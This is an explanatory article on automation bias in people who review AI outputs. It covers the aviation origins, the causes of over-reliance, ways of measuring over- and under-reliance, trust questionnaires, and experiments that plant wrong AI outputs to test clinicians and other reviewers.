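# Automation bias in human oversight of AI: how to study trust in AI outputs by experiment and fieldwork

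## What automation bias is and why human oversight depends on it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the available evidence. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of cockpit automation. It now concerns any organisation that uses an AI system to score or sort cases and has a person check the result.

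A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim and sees a high risk score for fraud. A risk score is a number or category that predicts how likely a person or case is to have a bad outcome. The system has picked up an unexplained deposit, but a letter in the file shows that the deposit was an insurance payout and that the claimant declared it. The caseworker is the reviewer, the person whose job is to check the output and accept or reject it. The caseworker can open an investigation or override the score, which means making a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

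Opening the investigation would be a commission error, which means acting on a wrong automated output. If the next claimant gets a low score and the caseworker closes the file without noticing the forged payslips in it, that is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. It describes the caseworker's checking rather than any single decision, and a complacent caseworker can go for months without an error if the system happens to make none.

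Trust is also different from reliance. Trust is an attitude or expectation about how well a system will perform, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, so researchers measure it by observing behaviour. A caseworker may distrust the fraud score but follow it anyway, because overriding it requires a form and a supervisor's signature. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

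A reviewer can improve on the system's accuracy only in the cases the system gets wrong, and those are the cases where automation bias causes harm. If the caseworker follows every score, the office makes the same errors it would have made without one, while everyone involved believes someone has checked the scores. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight.

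### Origins in aviation

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, named the tendency automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early result from a simulated engine fire in 1992. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

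In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation uncritically and without regard to its limits, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have done better than the person. Lee and See related both to a single standard in 2004: trust should match what the system can do. By that standard, the merit of a campaign to make staff trust a tool more or less depends on how good the tool is.

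### The 1999 experiment

The 1992 comparison left open whether people with an automated aid miss things they would otherwise have caught. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this directly in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this line of work, Skitka describes what is evidently the same experiment, with the same sample size and error rates.

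Eighty undergraduates, earning course credit, each worked alone on a simple computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 such events in total. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

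| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with no message from the aid: average missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong directive: average followed | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| 88 with correct advice: average answered correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100: average answered correctly | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group resisted all six wrong directives. (One figure in the report to NASA does not fit the rest: its discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, where its own average gives 59%.)

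The last two rows of the table deserve more attention than they get. The published abstract reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over the whole session. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. At those rates, and if people behaved no differently, the aid would have stopped having a net benefit once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in real offices or cockpits.

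The participants were students, though accounts of the work sometimes call them pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) correctly reports 80 student volunteers but later calls them pilots. The article also describes separate trials in which professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

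Professional experience evidently does not protect against automation bias, but the 41% and 65% figures come from novices who had done two five-minute practice runs. Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who also studied professional pilots, found from the pilots' questionnaires that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is a warning for anyone who plans to study automation bias by interview.

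### Why people follow a wrong output

The remedy for automation bias depends on its cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it points organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address every cause of the behaviour.

Mosier and Skitka attributed automation bias to people's tendency to avoid mental effort where they can, since following an automated cue is easier than checking other information. Skitka tested this explanation with a written scenario that gave participants the information they would otherwise have had to look for. Seventy students read that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and were told how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average choice was 0.01, and they mostly followed whichever source was more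 reliable. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they check and then discount what they find. However, the scenario involved no joystick task or time pressure, so it shows only that people can weigh evidence fairly when it is given to them.

In the 1999 study, the aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in the directives it gave. The students who used it estimated its reliability at about 82% but still followed most of its wrong directives, so overestimating the aid does not explain the results well.

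Divided attention is another possible explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The joystick task involves this kind of competition. A caseworker reading one file at a time has no competing task, but Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces.

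People can also fail to take in information they have looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system, most of them with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew what each one had checked. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven had skipped part of the evidence, but the other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had slowed down over the contradictory readings, whereas those who missed it spent no longer on them than usual, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

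Some researchers emphasise responsibility. People work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as one of the group. In the 1999 sample, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They reported this feeling after the task, though, and may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Mosier and colleagues found that the professional pilots who felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but manipulating accountability did not significantly change performance. On this evidence, an organisation cannot make staff feel responsible by announcing that they are accountable.

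Or perhaps the deference is reasonable. If a system is right more often than the reviewer, deferring to it in doubtful cases will reduce errors overall. This defence largely fails for the students in the 1999 experiment, because they knew that the gauges were never wrong. A benefits file, however, may be incomplete, and the score may draw on records that the caseworker cannot see, so it is much harder in an office than in a simulator to say that a reviewer should have known better.

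### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues (*Philosophy & Technology*) sort these cases by what the reviewer did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the output without consulting available evidence, like a caseworker who never opens the letter about the insurance payout. In strong automation bias, the reviewer pays attention to the evidence but follows the output anyway, like a caseworker who reads the letter, understands what it means and still opens the investigation.

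Jovchevski and colleagues attach different blame to the weak and strong forms of automation bias. The weak form resembles negligence, a failure to take the care that the job demands. The strong form is a surrender of judgement, in which the reviewer had the means to reach the right answer but treated the system as the higher authority. Either charge requires that a person with the right expertise could realistically have recognised the contradiction. If workload or poor design made checking impracticable, they do not count the error as automation bias, so they would treat errors in an office that allows two minutes per file as a management problem. They also exclude deference motivated by self-protection, citing a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many respondents doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk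 of a decision.

Apparent cases of the strong form may just be sensible deference by people who are unsure of themselves. The paper's main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias.

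They concede that the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence, but argue that confidence is irrelevant because trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's competence warrants. They imagine a loan officer who defers to a high-risk label while knowing that the system's data underrepresents applicants of this kind. That officer does seem biased, however unsure of their own judgement, but only because they have a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. We don't know whether the pathologists had any such reason. Classifying their deferrals by outcome therefore counts the same habit as bias in 38 cases and as good judgement in 29.

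A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which the paper also describes, provides better evidence. Participants in a trust game judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as a human expert's had no significant effect. The participants had formed a view and dropped it for the AI in particular, though they were playing a game with strangers, not carrying out a professional duty.

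To detect the weak form, a study needs a log of the evidence each reviewer opened. To detect the strong form, it needs the reviewer's own judgement, and preferably their confidence in it, recorded before the AI's output appears. Even then, the eleven students who opened the contrary evidence but may not have taken it in would look like strong cases. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked participants which readings they had opened and what those readings showed. They concluded that commission errors can arise from incomplete checking, from actively discounting contrary evidence, and from inattentive looking.

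### The opposite failure, and the current assessment

A caseworker who has seen the fraud score go badly wrong twice may start to ignore it, even when it is right. Dietvorst and colleagues documented this behaviour, called algorithm aversion, in 2015. They found that people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called this kind of under-reliance disuse. A reviewer who rejects every output would get a perfect score in a study that counts only the wrong outputs reviewers accept, so researchers also have to measure how often reviewers reject correct ones.

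The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since the first edition in January 2025, and the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report gives most prominence to an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they held favourable attitudes towards AI, which gives some support to both the mental-economy and trust-based accounts of automation bias.

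Bengio and colleagues sometimes use "automation bias" loosely. They define it as over-reliance on outputs while discounting contradictory information, which fits the strong form better than the weak. They also include a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions shifted people's opinions, although there was no correct answer against which to judge those opinions. There is still little research on AI at work. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies and described research on modern AI-driven settings as limited. Bengio and colleagues add that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice.

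## Choosing a measure of over-reliance

A measure of over-reliance has to identify the cases in which the AI was wrong and the reviewer would otherwise have been right. That requires the ground truth (the correct answer), the AI's answer, and the answer the reviewer would have given alone. An office that wants to know whether its caseworkers over-rely on a fraud score can count how often they agree with it, check how many of their decisions are right, or ask them how much they trust it, but all of these figures can look good while caseworkers are giving up correct judgements.

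Researchers ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the AI's advice, then ask again afterwards. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) took this procedure from research on how people use advice from other people. The paper points out that without the first answer, nobody can tell whether the AI persuaded the reviewer or confirmed what the reviewer already thought.

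### Agreement and accuracy in a worked example

Suppose a reviewer judges 200 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI is right in 160 cases and the reviewer's first answer is right in 140.

| | Reviewer's first answer right | Reviewer's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 112 | 48 |
| AI wrong | 28 | 12 |

The reviewer and the AI initially agree in 124 cases, including 12 that both get wrong, and we can assume that the reviewer leaves those 124 answers alone. They disagree in the other 76. The AI alone is right in 48 of these, and the reviewer switches to its answer in 36. The reviewer alone is right in the remaining 28, but still switches to the AI's answer in 14.

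The final answers match the AI's in 174 cases, an agreement rate of 87%. This rate overstates how much the reviewer deferred to the AI, because 124 of those answers already matched before the reviewer saw any advice. The reviewer switched to the AI's answer in the other 50 cases, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether those switches were good. Depending on which 50 answers the reviewer changed, final accuracy could have been anywhere from 67% to 93%.

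Actual final accuracy is 81% (112 + 36 + 14 = 162 cases). This beats the reviewer's 70% alone and, just barely, the 80% that the office would get by always deferring to the AI. Very different reviewers could have produced the same 81%:

| Reviewer | Switches to right advice (of 48) | Keeps own right answer (of 28) | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 36 | 14 | 81% | 87% |
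| One who almost always defers | 48 | 2 | 81% | 99% |
| One who never gives up a right answer | 22 | 28 | 81% | 73% |
| One who switches in the wrong cases | 22 | 0 | 67% | 87% |

An office that tracked only accuracy would rate the first three the same. If the AI became less accurate after an update, the one who almost always defers to it would become less accurate too.

Pooled scores cause the same problem in real experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured an overall rate of appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to follow the AI, with no sign that they helped anyone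 tell good advice from bad.

### Measures that use the first answer

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) | 0.66, averaged over the 76 disagreements |
| Negative consultation rate | right first answers that wrong advice overturned ÷ all cases | 14 ÷ 200 = 7% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 36 ÷ 48 = 75% |
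| Relative self-reliance | own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the reviewer was right | 14 ÷ 28 = 50% |

Weight of advice suits numerical judgements. A caseworker who puts the chance of fraud at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. A group can also average 0.5 when half its members ignore the AI and half copy it. Because the calculation doesn't use a right answer, researchers can apply it to judgements that have none, but it can't show whether a change was an improvement.

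The negative consultation rate, used in studies of medical decision aids, measures the harm directly. But the 7% rate looks low only because the denominator includes 172 cases in which this harm could not have happened. In the cases where it could, the reviewer followed the wrong advice half the time. The rate also falls automatically as the AI improves, because there is less wrong advice to follow, and it doesn't measure under-reliance.

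Some studies count how often people end up with the AI's wrong answer. Here that is 26 of the AI's 40 errors, or 65%. But in 12 of those 26 cases, the reviewer had made the same mistake unaided, so attributing all 26 to the AI would overstate its influence.

Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, leave out every case in which a person's first answer agrees with the advice. Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. A study needs to report both, because a change to the interface can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw feature-based explanations, but kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw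 no explanation.

The rates are also easy to misread if the AI's accuracy isn't reported with them. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer in only 30% of cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right, which the researchers call severe under-reliance. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised the first rate to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and left the second about the same. But the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time, while participants without explanations were right 55% of the time on their own. Anyone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore all of it, so the 30% may reflect reasonable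 caution.

Studies also use different names for the same sequence of answers, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows. When a reviewer switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", while the term in another scheme is "beneficial over-reliance". The review found little research on whether any of these schemes is valid across fields. If a study publishes its raw counts, as with the 76 disagreements above, readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

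### Trust questionnaires

Researchers who lack a ground truth, or the time to establish one, often use a questionnaire instead. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used one in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all 12.

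*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption by showing 1,485 people in the United States videos of self-driving cars and chatbots that performed well or badly. The bad chatbot stated, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The ratings clearly separated good systems from bad ones, but a single scale fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though they still missed one of the usual thresholds for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores. They also note that, by one estimate, more than half of publications alter the wording of established trust questionnaires, and that researchers rarely check whether the altered versions still work.

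McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, view the scale more favourably. They too found two clusters of statements, but they kept the single average and judged it valid and reliable. They also produced a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. In their first study, 270 people read a short story about an AI application, then rated their trust in it and their intention to follow it. A statistical model that included trust scores explained over 70% of the variation in intentions. This is a strong result, but it only covers stated intentions, because participants had no actual advice to follow.

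The questionnaire item "I am familiar with the system" is especially suspect in an office. Agreeing with it raises the trust score, even for a caseworker who is familiar with the tool because years of use have taught them its faults.

Trust scores are usually only weakly related to behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies and found a low average correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that neither Jian-type scores nor a general tendency to trust technology predicted how 17 military aviators used automation in a simulator, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate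 relationship.

Newer work on AI finds a slightly stronger link between reported trust and reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between questionnaire scores and following AI advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, the only kind of trust that predicted reliance was trust in the system's competence, and its effect was small. People can even rely heavily on AI they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up facts and shallow reasoning but still relied on AI heavily.

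Even if trust scores correlated perfectly with how often people follow the AI, the questionnaire would not measure over-reliance, because the correlation would not show whether people follow the AI when it is wrong. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), neither a high nor a low trust score can establish good judgement. Trust scores become more informative when researchers change the system's reliability and check whether trust changes to match.

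### How much reliance is rational

In the worked example, the AI is right in 48 of the 76 disagreements, or 63%. A reviewer who knew only this should switch to the AI's answer every time, which would give 80% accuracy. Doing better requires information about the individual case, such as a document that the AI never received. The reviewer in the example evidently had some, because they reached 81% accuracy by switching in 50 of the 76 cases, while switching in 50 at random would have given about 77%.

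The Bayesian benchmark makes this precise. It describes an ideal reasoner who starts from their own estimate and adjusts it by exactly as much as the AI's output justifies:

Updated odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI produces a given output when the condition is present as when it is absent. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, the odds are 1 to 4. If the AI's output is eight times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, and is based on entirely separate information from the radiologist's, the odds become 2 to 1 and the ideal reasoner reports 67%.

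Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far real radiologists depart from this. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, with and without an AI's probability estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They scored the answers against the judgements of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers towards the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

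To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to radiologists' reported probabilities:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from own information)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1. A low *b* means neglect of the AI, and a *d* above 1 means overconfidence in one's own information. Agarwal and colleagues reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI more weight than their own information (*b* greater than *d*), which is narrower than the usual meaning. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own information roughly the right weight and the AI's far too little. With those weights, the radiologist who should have reported 67% would report 34%.

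Neglect explains why the radiologists gained so little, but not why the AI sometimes made them worse. A person who under-reacts still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. Yet accuracy fell when the AI's estimate was in the uncertain middle range, which cancelled out the gains from cases where it was confident that disease was absent. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists looked at the same X-ray as the AI but treated its estimate as an independent opinion. Suppose the AI's estimate reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. The estimate then adds nothing, and our radiologist should stay at 20% but still moves to 34%. This is over-reliance, though the same habit produces under-reliance when the AI's evidence is new.

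Other professions may err for different reasons. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring described a similar experiment with fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. The main cause was overconfidence in their own information. Both the fact-checkers and the radiologists under-use the AI, but evidence of its track record seems more likely to help the radiologists, and feedback on their own mistakes more likely to help the fact-checkers.

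This method is hard to apply because reviewers have to give probabilities and judge the same cases with and without the AI. Only 68 of the 227 radiologists did so, 33 of them with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. And the specialists' consensus is not a confirmed diagnosis. The averages also hide wide variation, since 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Moehring says generative AI has no natural Bayesian benchmark.

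### Relying the right amount in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that works with plain decisions. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The reviewer in the example chose the AI's answer in 50 of 76 disagreements, or 66%. Someone who picked the right answer every time would have chosen the AI's in 48, or 63%. The reviewer therefore over-relied by this definition, by only two cases.

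Guo and colleagues then measure how much accuracy is lost to each kind of mistake. The best possible use of both answers would give 94% accuracy (188 cases). A reviewer who also switched 50 times, but chose the cases perfectly, would score 93%. The actual reviewer scored 81%. Of the 13 points lost, one comes from switching too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 12 come from switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss, so telling this reviewer to trust the AI less would achieve almost nothing. In monitoring tasks, signal detection measures make a similar distinction between the ability to tell faults from normal readings and the readiness to report a fault.

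The 94% is a ceiling calculated with hindsight. The case files may not contain enough information for anyone to reach it, in which case discrimination loss includes errors that no reviewer could have avoided. Guo and colleagues used this kind of ceiling when they reanalysed three published experiments, then confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

In one of the three experiments, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations did not improve performance, and they suspected that the explanations encouraged over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI too often, but Guo and colleagues found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews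 that even an ideal combination of human and AI judgments barely beat the AI alone. An experiment like that can't show much benefit from human review, however well people use the AI's advice.

The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, bears on whether asking for a first answer changes the behaviour researchers want to measure. People predicting re-arrest were about equally accurate whether they gave a first answer before seeing the AI's prediction or saw it straight away. Guo and colleagues warn against relying on this result because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

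### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

An organisation will want to know whether a reviewer with an AI does better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experimental studies to find out. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combining them brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. The losses fit Agarwal and colleagues' account of people making poor use of a superior system, but a pooled score can't show whether people rejected the AI's right answers or followed its wrong ones.

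The same team now runs a version that updates itself, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and coded the studies, and the team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts the result in a particular office. The update covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is a closer guide to risk scores.

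Vendors will prefer to quote the comparison with people working alone, which is a low bar. The reviewer in the worked example improved by 11 points with the AI, but would have gained 10 of those points by always deferring to it. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include a score for the AI alone. For the rest, we can't tell whether the people improved on what the AI would have achieved alone. An office that already has the ground truth for its test cases can avoid this gap by scoring the AI's own answers on the same cases.

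## Running experiments with planted AI errors

A planted error is a wrong AI output that researchers insert to see whether reviewers catch it. In ordinary work, it can take months to find out that an output was wrong, and a good system makes too few mistakes to study easily. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every case and decide which cases the AI gets wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used this design with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A suggested category appeared with every image. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the product, and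 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did best on the wrongly labelled cases, but even they got most of them wrong. Whether bad advice explains the inexperienced group's drop of 60 percentage points in accuracy depends on how the researchers chose the cases, the errors and the comparison.

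### Choosing the cases and planting the errors

Each case needs a correct answer established independently of the AI's output. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service on 60 mammograms, and took the correct answers from pathology results or three years of follow-up. A benefits office can use closed claims if investigators examined them regardless of their fraud score. If the office investigated only high-scoring claims, its records will show a low-scoring claim with forged payslips as honest.

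Setting the error rate involves a trade-off between session length and realism. The AI was wrong in 12 of Dratsch and colleagues' 40 cases (30%) and on 28 of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms (47%). If a system errs in 5% of cases, a reader has to work through 240 of them to meet 12 errors, and few professionals have the time. But people who meet an error in every third case may decide that the system is poor, or that someone is testing them, and check harder than they would at work. Research on visual search suggests that frequent errors are also easier to catch. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. He was discussing cancers, but a caseworker who hasn't seen the AI fail for a month is in a similar position. Researchers can check whether the error rate affects their results by giving a second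 group fewer errors.

Ideally, researchers choose at random which cases get a wrong output, and rotate the wrong outputs so that each case carries right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. Otherwise, errors people make because a case is difficult can look like automation bias. The risk is greatest when researchers use a real system's mistakes, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people without AI help were right on 71.3% of the examples the AI got right, but on only 61.5% of those it got wrong.

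Planting errors at random can produce ones that no real system would make. In a 2026 experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues started from a real system's output on 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category, which made those recommendations wrong but kept them plausible.

A planted error also has to be detectable without being absurd. Hardly anyone will follow an absurd output, and following the AI isn't bias if nothing in the file contradicts it. A pilot in which people judge the cases without the AI will show whether the file contains enough evidence to reach the right answer. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a good example from a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. One of the trial's written cases was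 a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The planted advice gave the wrong diagnosis, ALS, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A physician could catch this error from the antibodies or the missing test.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, planted an error that no single case could reveal. In two experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless:

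| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it, whatever the label | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for each label (0 to 100) | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both labels | 50 | 0 |

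The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the unfavourable one. Both groups had the same chance of recovering, so the physicians had evidence against the labels. But because they followed the labels, the average physician left only about three favourably labelled patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug, which was part of the evidence they needed to judge it.

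Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer, since they knew nothing else about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. This justifies their treatment decisions better than their effectiveness ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. But the experiments don't show that the physicians deferred because of the AI's authority. No group saw the same labels attributed to a person, and lay participants in the team's 2025 experiments had behaved in much the same way with labels that the instructions did not present as an AI's.

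### Choosing a control group

According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared their results with readings done without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms the radiologists would have got right alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the clinical evidence, Sánchez (2026) credits the study with strong internal validity because each radiologist read cases with both correct and incorrect AI suggestions. That seems generous, because the 60-point gap combines the harm from bad suggestions, the help from good ones and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

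Taib and colleagues had readers judge the same 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the tool and 39% with it, which is a large rise in omission errors. On the 14 healthy patients for whom the tool had raised false alarms, the readers did better with the tool. They correctly cleared 21% of these patients on their own and a median of 39% with it. Without the first round for comparison, clearing only 39% would have looked like severe automation bias.

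One reason may be that a false alarm with a low score can still reassure a reader. The tool displayed a prompt for any region scoring 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy patient whose prompts scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on this image without AI, and two did so with it. A reader could reasonably take a score of 10 as good news, even though the researchers counted it as a false alarm. Researchers studying any tool that gives risk scores face the same difficulty and have to decide in advance which scores count as wrong. Practice may also have helped, since every reader did the unaided round first.

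Other experiments with an unaided baseline find smaller losses than the 60-point gap. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians lost 11.3 points of diagnostic accuracy when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants lost 4.8 points when the AI was wrong and gained 13.4 when it was right.

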